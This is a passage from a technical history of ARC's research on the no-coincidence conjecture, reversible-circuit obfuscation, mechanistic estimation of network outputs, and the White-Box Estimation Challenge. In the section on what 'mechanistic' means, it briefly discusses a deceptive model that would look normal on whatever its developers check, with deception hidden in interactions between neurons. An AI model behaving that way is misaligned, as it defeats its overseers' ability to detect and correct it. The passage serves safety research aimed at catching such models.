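People disagree mostly about that last step. When someone asked why a circuit drawn at random from those with P should have a short explanation, Neyman replied that ARC had tried this with small reversible circuits, and in each case one could see from the circuit why P held. He acknowledged that this did not settle the question for large circuits, where he relied on the no-coincidence intuition.

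The experiment is weak evidence for the conjecture, which covers every circuit with P, however rare or contrived. Small circuits have little room for hidden structure, and random sampling mostly finds circuits that have P for the most common reasons, such as a wire that always flips.

Neyman also reported that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. This was an informal impression from someone who has a doctorate from Columbia University's theory group and had discussed the conjecture with a few professors.

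### Why 99% is easier than 100%

One reason to doubt the conjecture is that it resembles NP = coNP, which ARC itself rejects. ARC responds that 99% of random objects look random, but not 100%. For example, the share of zeros in a random string of ten million bits almost certainly lies between 49.9% and 50.1%, but one string of that length contains only zeros. A verifier that never made mistakes would have to judge such exceptions correctly, whereas $V$ may wrongly accept them.

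The circuits that make P coNP-hard show how much this helps. Each encodes an ordinary circuit $D$ and has P exactly when $D$ never outputs 1. Deciding whether $D$ ever outputs 1 may be very hard, but no gate in these circuits changes the first $n$ wires. Only 1 in 70 of the reversible three-bit gates leaves a given wire unchanged, so for $n=20$ the chance that a particular wire passes unchanged through all 400 layers of a random circuit is about $10^{-738}$. $V$ can therefore accept every circuit whose first $n$ wires never change, whatever $D$ computes. It will wrongly accept many circuits, but random circuits almost never have this form. So one can consistently believe the conjecture and reject NP = coNP.

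### How rare P provably is

ARC's case also depends on P being rare among random circuits. Hilton wrote that if P were common, it would make no sense to call it an outrageous coincidence, and he thought ARC would have to abandon the conjecture. The previous section used the near-independence of pairs of outputs to derive an upper bound of about $2^{-n}$ on the probability that a random circuit satisfies P. Stronger theorems about near-independence give stronger bounds.

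Four-wise independence extends to any number $k$ of inputs. A family of random circuits is $\varepsilon$-approximately $k$-wise independent if every event's probability is within $\varepsilon$ of its value under exact independence. Gay and colleagues proved that, for random circuits on $m$ wires whose gates act on neighbouring wires in a fixed pattern, a depth of about $mk^2$ is enough to reach $\varepsilon = 2^{-mk}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

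Their proof follows $k$ strings through the circuit at once. Each random gate changes the list of strings, so the list takes a random walk among roughly $2^{mk}$ possible lists. If the walk has spectral gap $g$, each step multiplies the remaining distance from randomness by about $1-g$. Gay and colleagues showed that a single random gate gives a gap of at least about $1/(mk)$. About $mk/g$, or $m^2k^2$, gates are therefore enough to bring the distance down to $2^{-mk}$. Each layer holds about $m/3$ gates, which gives a depth of about $mk^2$.

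They also arranged the wires in a square grid and alternated between mixing rows and columns. This reduces the depth to about $\sqrt{m}\,k^3$ but increases the error to $2^{-\sqrt{m}k}$. In both layouts, the depth's dependence on $m$ is the best possible, because a shallower circuit would contain two wires too far apart to influence each other.

ARC's recipe applies gates to randomly chosen wires. *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024) studies circuits closer to this, and shows that about $mk\log(1/\varepsilon)$ gates suffice when each gate acts on a random set of three wires. For an error of $2^{-mk}$, this is again about $m^2k^2$ gates. ARC's circuits have $n^3$ gates on $3n$ wires, so results of this kind suggest near-independence for $k$ up to roughly $\sqrt{n}$.

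With $k=4$, we can bound the probability of P using the fourth power of the deviation from the mean. The number of inputs that violate P has a mean of $\mu = 2^n$, and its deviation from the mean has an average fourth power of about $3\mu^2$. The chance that no input violates P is therefore at most about

$$\frac{3\mu^2}{\mu^4} = 3 \times 4^{-n},$$

which for $n=20$ is about 3 in a trillion. Larger values of $k$ give still smaller bounds.

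No method could lower the bound to $e^{-2^n}$, because simple mechanisms such as a flipped wire produce P much more often than that. Results of this type also can't show that random circuits are pseudorandom. A polynomial-time program can query any polynomial number of inputs, so $k$ would have to grow faster than every polynomial. Gay and colleagues point out that this would require circuits of more than polynomial size. The theorems support ARC's premise that P is rare, but leave open whether every exception has a recognisable reason.

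### Truths without short reasons

Some critics doubt that every exception has an explanation. Stephen Wolfram has argued that many simple programs are computationally irreducible, meaning there is no quicker way to find out what they do than to run them. On this view, most truths about programs have no explanation beyond the result of running them. Similarly, Gödel's speed-up theorem shows that some theorems have only enormously long proofs in one system but very short proofs in a stronger one. The critics add that replacing proofs with heuristic arguments wouldn't help, because any formal system of heuristic arguments would have similar gaps.

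Hilton replies that most unexplained truths are not surprising enough to need a reason. A statement that takes $k$ bits to specify needs one only if its probability is much lower than $2^{-k}$. Suppose an arbitrary cellular automaton, a grid of cells that follow a fixed rule, takes 15,000 bits to describe and is still running after 15,000 steps. There might be no explanation for this, but nobody would have put its probability near $2^{-15{,}000}$. P is different because specifying one of ARC's circuits for $n=20$ takes at most 190,000 bits, and a random permutation has P with probability about $2^{-1{,}500{,}000}$.

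This reply deals well with arbitrary facts about arbitrary programs, but Gödel's theorem suggests a harder case. Let $D$ read $n$ bits and output 1 only if they contain a proof of a contradiction in some powerful axiom system, together with the working needed to check it. If the system is consistent, $D$ never outputs 1, and the reversible circuit that encodes $D$ has property P. There might be no short reason for this in any system of arguments that we know how to check.

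$V$ can still accept this circuit because its first $n$ wires never change. But the unchanged wires hardly explain why P holds. If $D$ were a random function, it would avoid the output 1 with a probability of only $2^{-2^n}$, so P remains nearly as surprising as before. P holds because the axioms are consistent, and $V$ does not examine the axioms. Gödel's theorem is therefore a more serious problem for the informal principle that every outrageous coincidence has a reason than for the formal conjecture of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC expected the two to differ in this direction, and thought the conjecture more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons.

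### Hiding the structure of a circuit

One could try to make circuits that have P for no visible reason, instead of looking for them. A row of NOT gates has P for an obvious reason, and one could rewrite it until that reason is no longer visible. The result would still have P because it computes the same function. If this obfuscation works well enough, no efficient program can find the original structure.

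Canetti and colleagues proposed obfuscating reversible circuits using only small random changes. Their method repeatedly replaces a small group of gates with a different group that computes the same function. It chooses gates that interact. Reordering gates that don't affect each other would hide nothing, because anyone could put them back in a standard order.

In the first stage, each replacement is a few times larger than the group it replaces, so the circuit fills up with redundant gates. An attacker could reverse this by finding small groups and rewriting them with fewer gates. The second stage therefore replaces somewhat larger groups with new ones of the same size. This is meant to spread the redundancy so widely that no small group can be shortened. Canetti and colleagues describe their security analysis as "far from rigorous".

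They also showed how to obfuscate any reversible circuit, given a method that works on random ones. To hide a single gate, they take a random circuit, make two separate rewritings of it, and join the first to the reverse of the second. The combined circuit leaves every input unchanged, because its second half undoes its first. They repeat this until the combined circuit begins with the gate they want to hide, and then delete that gate. Each gate in their set is its own inverse, so the remaining circuit computes the same function as the deleted gate. Finally, they join the resulting circuits in the order of the original gates and rewrite the circuit around each join.

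The security proof depends on a new assumption, split-circuit pseudorandomness, that no efficient program can distinguish the results of two ways of randomly lengthening a circuit $C$. The first way is to draw a random circuit from among all the much longer ones that compute the same function as $C$. The second is to cut $C$ in two, choose a random circuit $R$, and join two long random circuits, one that computes the first part of $C$ followed by $R$ and another that undoes $R$ and then computes the rest of $C$. The assumption may be impossible to refute efficiently even if it is false, because nobody knows an efficient way to draw such circuits.

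An early implementation of the method failed. In November 2024, its developers offered a prize for simplifying a circuit of more than 200,000 gates in which they had hidden 1,024 random gates on 64 wires. *Breaking the \$10,000 iO Bounty* (2025) describes how the winner, Killari, built a table of the shortest ways to write small programs with up to four variables and three operations. Killari's program used this table to shorten small pieces of the circuit, shuffled operations that didn't affect each other, and tried again. It reduced the circuit to 1,023 gates, and later to fewer than 800. The developers said a bug had made the challenge easier. The result shows that this implementation was weak, but not whether the method can work.

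But the objection to ARC's conjecture doesn't depend on this one method. Canetti and colleagues note that other researchers have built obfuscation schemes with security proofs based on relatively well-understood assumptions, though these schemes are far too slow to use in practice. Research on reversible circuits has also continued. In *How to Encrypt with Random Reversible Circuits*, Canetti, Luo and Zhang (2026) studied public-key encryption in which the public key is an obfuscated cipher. Anyone can run the cipher to encrypt a message, but the obfuscation should prevent them from working out how to decrypt it. Canetti, Luo and Zhang showed that random reversible circuits have the kind of pseudorandomness this cipher needs if the split-circuit assumption holds.

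### Replaying the random choices

Even if obfuscation works perfectly, the objection can be answered. Obfuscation hides structure from programs that see only the circuit, whereas $V$ also receives advice about that particular circuit. This reply follows from the definition of the conjecture and is not a result from ARC or from Canetti and colleagues.

Let $G$ be a polynomial-time program that turns a string of random bits $r$ into a circuit $G(r)$, and suppose that every circuit it produces has P. $V$ can treat its advice $\pi$ as the random bits, run $G$ on them, and accept $C$ exactly when

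$$G(\pi) = C.$$

Every circuit that $G$ can produce then has advice that $V$ accepts, namely the random bits that produced it. $V$ accepts no other circuits, so it accepts only circuits with P, which are a tiny fraction of random circuits. This works however hard it is to tell from a circuit how $G$ built it, because $V$ reruns $G$ on the advice.

For a disguised row of NOT gates, the advice would be an ordered list of replacements. $V$ would start from the NOT gates and carry out each replacement. To check a replacement that involves nine wires, for example, it would only need to try $2^9 = 512$ inputs. If the final circuit matched $C$, this would prove that $C$ has P.

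A single $V$ can handle many generators. The advice could contain the code of $G$, a proof that $G$ only produces circuits with P, and the random bits $G$ used. $V$ would check the proof and run $G$ on those bits within a fixed polynomial time limit. So nobody can refute the conjecture just by writing a fast program, proving that its outputs always have P, and showing that they look random.

The guarantee that every output has P is important because $V$ cannot always accept every rewriting of the circuits it already accepts. $V$ might accept some circuits only because they have an unusual mix of gates. Almost any random circuit is a rewriting of some circuit like this, since one can create an unusual mix by adding many pairs of gates that cancel. If $V$ also accepted all rewritings of circuits with an unusual mix, it would accept nearly every circuit.

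$V$ needs no guarantee when a fast program can rebuild $C$ from a description at least eight bits shorter than the number of bits needed to pick out one of ARC's circuits. There are too few such descriptions to cover even 1% of the circuits, so $V$ can accept every circuit that has one, whether or not the circuit has P.

A counterexample to the conjecture would therefore need circuits with P that no fast generator of this kind produces and that no fast program can rebuild from a shorter description. Circuits from a generator that takes longer to run than $V$'s time limit might qualify. So might circuits that no efficient process is known to produce, such as one chosen at random from all the long circuits that compute the same function as a row of NOT gates. The split-circuit assumption concerns circuits chosen in this way.

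There are more than $2^{82{,}000}$ such circuits. The gate set that Canetti and colleagues use has about 1.7 million possible gates on 60 wires. Flipping all 60 bits takes 60 gates. Adding 3,970 arbitrary gates, each followed immediately by a copy of itself, gives a circuit of 8,000 gates that still flips every bit. These circuits are easy to explain because the added gates cancel in pairs, but other circuits compute the same function without such an obvious pattern.

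Lists of replacements can't explain all of these circuits unless NP equals coNP. Canetti and colleagues point out that if a short chain of small replacements connected every two circuits of equal size that compute the same function, the chain would be a short proof that the two are equivalent. So some pairs of equivalent circuits probably have no short chain between them. $V$ might still recognise these circuits in another way, as it can when a circuit's first $n$ wires never change. But nobody has shown that it always can, and for these circuits ARC's case again rests on the intuition that such an unlikely property must have a recognisable cause.

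### Reducing the share of mistakes

Another way to test the conjecture is to allow $V$ fewer mistakes. If one could always turn a verifier that wrongly accepts 1% of random circuits into one that never errs, the conjecture would imply NP = coNP, and most complexity theorists would conclude that the conjecture is false.

De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves a partial result of this kind. Here a mistake is a circuit that lacks P but that $V$ accepts with some advice. That advice and an input that violates P form a short certificate of the mistake, so recognising mistakes is in NP. Recognising circuits that lack P is NP-complete, so there is a polynomial-time translation $f$ from circuits to circuits such that $f(C)$ lacks P exactly when $C$ is a mistake.

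The new verifier accepts $C$ only if it receives advice that makes $V$ accept $C$ and further advice that makes $V$ accept $f(C)$. If $C$ has P, it is not a mistake, so $f(C)$ also has P and $V$ can accept both. If $C$ is a mistake, then $f(C)$ lacks P, and the new verifier avoids the mistake if $V$ rejects $f(C)$, which it may do.

But $V$ might also wrongly accept $f(C)$. De Bona therefore adds an assumption called Reduction-Regularity. Roughly, it says that one can always choose the translation so that at least some fixed fraction $\delta$ of the mistakes turn into circuits that the current verifier rejects. After $t$ rounds, the share of mistakes is then at most

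$$1\% \times (1-\delta)^t.$$

With $\delta = \tfrac12$, 14 rounds would bring it below one in a million.

If each translation squares the size of the circuit, each round can double the exponent in the verifier's running time. A verifier that originally took $|C|^2$ steps could then take $|C|^{32{,}768}$ after 14 rounds. The running time is still polynomial for any fixed share of mistakes $\varepsilon$, but the bound on it grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$.

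Reduction-Regularity might also be false. The standard construction showing that P is coNP-hard produces circuits whose first $n$ wires never change. A verifier that accepted all such circuits would accept every translated circuit, so $\delta$ would be zero. De Bona suggests combining several translations, which might remove any structure that $V$ recognises, and considers the assumption quite reasonable. Hilton said he didn't see why the assumption should be true.

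De Bona leans towards thinking that the conjecture is false. Hilton found the amplified version plausible, given how much computation it uses, and wrote that an unconditional proof of the amplification wouldn't greatly reduce his confidence in the conjecture. An amplification that used much less computation would count more strongly against the conjecture. Neyman observed that if the computation grew only in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, one could make $\varepsilon$ smaller than one divided by the number of circuits, and the verifier would then make no mistakes. For $n=20$, $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ would be about 190,000, which is feasible. De Bona thought such an amplification might follow from a stronger form of Reduction-Regularity together with an optimistic assumption about how fast the translations run. Neyman doubted there was an easy proof.

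Ilango and Lombardi (2025) use obfuscation to show that certain problems, including circuit satisfiability, are hard on average if they are hard in the worst case. A similar result for P and ARC's random circuits could close the gap between 99% and 100%. But a result about obfuscated circuits wouldn't automatically apply to ARC's random circuits, because the two are distributed differently.

### A version for neural networks

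Random reversible circuits are very different from the neural networks that ARC wants to explain, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Each layer of such a network multiplies its inputs by random weights, adds up the results, and applies an activation function $\sigma$ to each sum. Dunbar and Aaronson drew the weights from a normal distribution, scaled so that the typical size of the sums stays the same from layer to layer.

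In a very wide network, the sums that two different inputs produce at a given neuron are approximately jointly normal. If their correlation is $\rho$ in one layer, then in the next it is

$$c(\rho) = \frac{E[\sigma(z_1)\sigma(z_2)]}{E[\sigma(z)^2]},$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$. If $\rho$ is zero, the numerator is just $E[\sigma(z)]^2$, so uncorrelated inputs stay uncorrelated only if $\sigma$ has an average of zero. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that, under an approximation for wide networks, the correlation shrinks exponentially with depth exactly when $\sigma$ is nonlinear and has an average of zero. The result applies to any two inputs that are not multiples of each other.

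The function tanh qualifies because its positive and negative values cancel. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has an average of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4, so it doesn't. Subtracting this average from ReLU fixes the problem. The formula gives these correlations for two inputs that start at 0.5:

| Activation function | Start | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
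| ReLU | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ReLU minus its average | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

With plain ReLU, the correlation approaches 1, so a deep network gives nearly the same output for every input. It would not be surprising if such a network never produced a particular kind of output. ARC had the same problem with deep Boolean circuits that compute constant functions.

The theorem is weaker than the results for reversible circuits because real networks have finite width. In a network with $n$ neurons per layer, the remaining dependence between outputs is of order $1/n$, whereas in polynomial-size reversible circuits it is exponentially small. A neural network might need exponentially many neurons to make it that small.

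Dunbar and Aaronson then stated a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with $n$ inputs, $n$ outputs, $n$ neurons per layer and depth proportional to $\log n$. The surprising property is that no input of 1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. The verifier must meet the same requirements as in ARC's conjecture. They say they are agnostic about whether this version is true.

As stated, however, the property is not rare. Each output number is negative half the time, so a given input makes all $n$ of them negative with probability $2^{-n}$. There are $2^n$ inputs, so on average one of them does this. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have no such input, as is the case for ARC's circuits with $n$ idle wires. A verifier that must accept all of these can't reject 99% of random networks. ARC avoided this problem in its own conjecture by using $2^{2n}$ inputs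 and checking only $n$ output bits. Checking only half of the outputs could repair the neural-network version in a similar way. On average, $2^{n/2}$ inputs would then violate the property, and if the outputs were independent, the chance that none did would be about $e^{-2^{n/2}}$.

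## Late 2025 to mid-2026: Estimating a network's output as well as sampling does

Even a proof of the conjecture would not have told the Alignment Research Center (ARC) how to analyse a particular neural network, or whether one method of analysis was better than another. During 2025 ARC adopted the measurable goal of estimating a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains this goal and the belief behind it, the matching sampling principle. ARC had wanted structural estimates for years but had no standard for deciding when one was good enough. Now it could compare each new method with sampling, by experiment or by proof.

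An average can answer questions about safety. If a second program returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other, its average result is the probability of a catastrophe, which low probability estimation aims to find. ARC aims only to match sampling in general, because some computations have so little structure that no method does much better. It expects an estimator that matches sampling everywhere to do far better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure.

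### Stating the principle

Let $M_\theta$ be a network with architecture $M$ and parameters $\theta$, and let $x$ be a random input. ARC's first attempt at the principle was that every architecture has an estimator $G$, and every choice of $\theta$ has an advice string $\pi$ that describes the network's structure. The advice can be at most proportional in length to $\theta$. Given the advice and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, $G$ must meet three conditions:

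- It takes at most about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
- Its squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the network's output:

$$\big(G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon) - E_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)].$$

- It is mechanistic, which roughly means that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

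The limits on time and error come from sampling, since the average of $N$ random samples has an expected squared error equal to the variance divided by $N$. If the bank's network flags 20% of transfers, the variance is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $G$ may take as much time as 10,000 runs of the network, and its estimate may be off by at most 0.4 percentage points.

This version is trivial because $\pi$ can simply state the average. $G$ could then copy out the answer without any information about the network's structure. ARC fixed this by splitting the network's input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. $G$ must now estimate the average over $x$ for a randomly chosen $c$. In the bank's case, $c$ might be the history of an account and $x$ the details of a new transfer. If $c$ has 100 bits, there are about $10^{30}$ different averages, far too many to list in the advice.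 The condition on the error becomes

$$E_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

The error only has to be small on average over $c$. ARC can't require accuracy in every context, because $c$ might itself be a program that $M$ runs on $x$. The advice can't depend on $c$, so $G$ would have to analyse an arbitrary program without advice about it.

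ARC limits the length of the advice mainly because it hopes to learn the advice alongside the parameters during training. Its more philosophical reason is that it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have much more structure than its own description has room for.

### What "mechanistic" means

Random sampling meets the conditions on time and average error by definition, so the principle would be trivially true without the word "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of that word.

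"Mechanistic" means roughly the same as "deductive" in ARC's 2022 paper. Suppose a simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0 for a circuit with $n$ input bits, but a hundred test inputs all give 1. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator should estimate $100/2^n$, or about 0.0001 for $n=20$. If the circuit always outputs 1, the sampler is right and the mechanistic estimator is off by almost 1. ARC replies that such a circuit has a short explanation, and that the estimator should output 1 only once it is given that explanation.

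*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives ARC's usual rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to every part of a model as well as to the whole. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator must not assume that they are correlated in general. It also must not calculate the distribution of layer 4's activations analytically, draw 100 samples from it, and generalise from what later layers do with those samples. ARC is this strict because a deceptive model would look normal on whatever its developers checked, and so could its components.

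Winer also offers a looser picture, in which the estimator breaks a model into pieces that can't combine to produce deception. The pieces must be independent as well as simple, because a deceptive plan could exist in the interactions between neurons even though no single neuron can be deceptive. Many of ARC's estimators add up terms that nobody has reason to think are correlated.

ARC gives an example of how a method that is not allowed to generalise from samples could do as well as one that does. In it, a circuit has 100 input bits, and a simple argument gives an average output of 0.5 when the true average is 0.49. A sampler can detect the difference with about 10,000 samples. If the difference is too large to be luck, the circuit must have some structure that explains it. Perhaps several gates share inputs, in which case the advice can describe the correlation. Or perhaps only the first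 ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 settings. The advice then only needs to identify those ten bits, and the estimator can try every setting.

If the estimator can run only 512 settings in the time available, it can use 0.5 as the average output for the others. When the 1,024 outputs are effectively random, its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples.

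The argument works well for these two kinds of structure, but to cover all circuits it needs the no-coincidence principle. *Competing with sampling* gives no independent reason to think that short advice can always convey whatever luck can't explain. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* illustrates what the principle would imply with an example of two chess-playing networks. If the principle is right, one could estimate how often one network beats the other by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of their strategies, without having them play.

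### Building the explanation during training

The principle is only that good advice exists, but developers would also have to find it. ARC therefore has another version, called "train and explain". A training algorithm $T$ starts from a random seed $s$, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data, and produces the parameters $\theta$. An explaining algorithm $E$ starts from the same seed and produces the advice $\pi$. Its running time must be at most proportional to that of $T$. With this advice, $G$ must be accurate on average over both seeds and contexts.

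$E$ is meant to track training and record each piece of structure as it forms in the weights. If this takes as long as training, it doubles the cost of making the model, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe. The original version of the principle is the special case in which $T$ and $E$ both have unlimited time, so $T$ can produce the worst possible parameters and $E$ the best possible advice.

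$G$ doesn't have to check the advice. Suppose a training algorithm tries thousands of settings and keeps the one with the highest average output, which is high partly by luck. $E$ can record this as it happens, but there may be no short argument that would convince anyone who hadn't watched, so $G$ has to use the record without checking it. ARC accepts this because the condition on the error already guarantees that $E$'s advice leads to accurate estimates. Making the advice checkable would require multiplying the time $G$ is allowed by about the number of parameters, which ARC doesn't expect to be practical.

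### Half-spaces, logical formulas and permanents

ARC began with problems whose parameters are all random, so there is no special structure to explain and $G$ needs no advice. The first problem involves $k$ random directions $v_1, \ldots, v_k$ in $n$-dimensional space. Each direction defines a half-space, the set of points $x$ with $v_i \cdot x \ge 0$. The task is to estimate the probability that a random point lies in all $k$ half-spaces, which is also the probability that a random one-layer ReLU network with $k$ neurons outputs only zeros.

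Each half-space contains half of all points, so assuming independence gives an estimate of $2^{-k}$. However, random directions are not exactly perpendicular. In 100 dimensions, two of them typically have a dot product of about 0.1 in size. If it is $+0.1$, the exact probability for the pair is

$$\frac14 + \frac{\arcsin(0.1)}{2\pi} \approx 26.594\%.$$

We can get almost the same answer by replacing each yes-or-no condition with its best linear approximation. For normally distributed $x$, the approximation is $\frac12 + v_i \cdot x/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The average product of the two approximations is $\frac14 + 0.1/(2\pi)$, or 26.592%.

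ARC's algorithm applies this idea repeatedly, multiplying in one half-space at a time and replacing the result with its best polynomial approximation of degree at most $d$. Here $d$ is the largest whole number for which $n^d \le 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 dimensions and a budget equal to 10,000 samples, $d$ is 2. The algorithm then calculates the final polynomial's average exactly. Ordinary regression would need about $1/\varepsilon^4$ steps to fit each polynomial, which is too slow. ARC reduced this to roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, a standard family whose members are uncorrelated for normally distributed inputs.

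The same approach works for random $k$-CNF formulas. Such a formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of $k$ variables to have a specified value. The task is to estimate what fraction of all settings satisfy every clause. A clause with three variables rules out one setting in eight, so treating two clauses as independent gives an estimate of $\frac78 \times \frac78 = \frac{49}{64}$. If the clauses share one variable, the true fraction is $\frac{50}{64}$ when they specify the same value for it and $\frac{48}{64}$ when they specify opposite values. A long formula contains many such overlaps. ARC's algorithm adds one clause at a time and keeps only the information about earlier clauses that is likely to matter most for the remaining ones.

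In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) later reported an estimator for these formulas that beats sampling by a logarithmic factor. They conjectured that such a gain is always possible, but an OpenAI model refuted the conjecture.

ARC also studied permanents of random matrices. Dividing the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix by $n!$ gives the average of its $n!$ products, which one can estimate by sampling. This average is easy to estimate when every entry is 1 or −1 with equal probability, because the products are uncorrelated and always guessing zero has a mean squared error of $1/n!$. A sampler would need about $n!$ samples to do as well, or 3.6 million for a $10 \times 10$ matrix. For a harder kind of random matrix, in which the products are correlated, ARC's method still did noticeably worse than sampling.

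### Wide random networks

In May 2026 ARC published its main result so far, for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), basic networks in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the inputs follow a normal distribution. ARC's algorithm uses the weights of one particular network to estimate its average output over all inputs, without running the network. Most earlier theory about random networks instead fixes an input and averages over the possible weights.

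The algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation, the method from 2022 that passes means, covariances and higher-order relations from one step of a computation to the next. A neuron in the first layer adds up normally distributed inputs, so its sum is exactly normal. If the sum has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average after ReLU is

$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

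where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area under it to the left. The outputs of ReLU are no longer normal. But a neuron in the next layer adds up many of them, so its sum is nearly normal again if the network is wide. The higher cumulants measure the remaining difference. The algorithm tracks them up to some order $K$, so that $K=1$ mainly covers means and $K=2$ adds covariances.

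The 2022 method needed some changes to match sampling. The rule for passing covariances through ReLU is an infinite series in powers of the covariance, and the algorithm has to truncate it. This causes little error for two different neurons in a network of width $n$, because their covariance is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$ and its higher powers soon become negligible. But a neuron's covariance with itself, its variance, doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so truncating that series leaves an error that remains however wide the network is. ARC therefore uses a different calculation for terms that involve the same neuron more than once. When the researchers left out this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width.

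For $K=2$, updating all the covariances takes about $n^3$ steps per layer, about the same as running $n$ samples through it. Averaging $n$ samples gives a squared error of around $1/n$, while the algorithm's is around $1/n^2$. At width $n=256$, these are $1/256$ and $1/65{,}536$, apart from constant factors that depend on depth. For higher orders, a more compact way of storing the cumulants saves another factor of $n$.

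The researchers proved that, for any fixed number of layers, the algorithm can reach a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time $n/\varepsilon^2$, while sampling takes $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The theorem applies when $\varepsilon^2$ is at most about $1/n^2$ but no smaller than some fixed power of $1/n$. It also assumes a polynomial activation function, which ReLU is not. The researchers believe the proof extends to ReLU, but their evidence for ReLU comes from experiments.

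In those experiments, on networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its test inputs more evenly than random sampling does, improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) says that the algorithms often take longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has optimised the code.

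The results for rare events matter most for ARC's purposes. The researchers changed the last layer so that each output was 1 if a neuron's sum exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output a small probability. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities around two in a million with an error under 30%. That many samples would usually include no examples of such an event, and guessing zero would be more accurate than sampling. The algorithm stayed more accurate than sampling and three other methods until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

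One can also train a network on these estimates, because they change smoothly with the weights. The researchers trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 without showing it any examples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights and training makes the student's weights less random.

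### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In late May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a public contest to improve on these algorithms. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) allowed any method, including sampling, and encouraged contestants to use AI models. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

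Each entry is a program that receives the weights of random ReLU networks and estimates the average output of every neuron in the last layer, within a limited budget of arithmetic operations. Under AIcrowd's published rules, the score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used. The multiplier is at least one half, so that guesses that use very little compute can't win. If a program exceeds its budget, AIcrowd replaces its estimates with zeros. The final ranking depends on networks that no contestant has seen.

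According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the networks in the first main round had 32 layers, four times as many as in the warm-up, and a width of 256, and the prizes totaled \$50,000. The compute budget was enough to run each network about 65,000 times.

Sampling did better than ARC had hoped. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, describes problems with cumulant propagation. Errors in each layer's estimated means pass to the next layer almost undiminished, so they accumulate over 32 layers. The benefit of tracking third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32. Fourth-order cumulants needed more than 122 gigabytes of memory.

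The most accurate published entry combined the two approaches: it used a quick structural analysis to find neurons that were almost always on or off, and used its samples on the uncertain ones. Two other teams independently replaced random inputs with the same fixed set of 66,048 directions. Averages over this set are exact for every polynomial of degree 5 or less. A deep ReLU network is not such a polynomial, so beyond that degree the method still assumes that the untested directions behave like the tested ones. The method uses no randomness but still breaks ARC's rule. The leading entries had squared errors roughly 100 times smaller than any of these, but their creators had not explained how they worked.

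For Phase 2, with \$100,000 in prizes, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. ARC conjectures that the squared error of its algorithm grows with the ratio of depth to width, roughly as the $K$th power of that ratio. By this measure the Phase 2 networks are like the four-layer ones on which ARC's algorithm had already won:

| Networks | Width | Layers | Depth ÷ width | Performance of cumulant propagation |
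|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's experiments | 256 | 2 | 1/128 | About 1,000 times better than sampling |
| ARC's experiments | 256 | 4 | 1/64 | 10 to 100 times better than sampling |
| ARC's experiments | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Worse than sampling at fourth order |
| Challenge, Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Behind variations of sampling |
| Challenge, Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | An entry ranked about 10th before the deadline |

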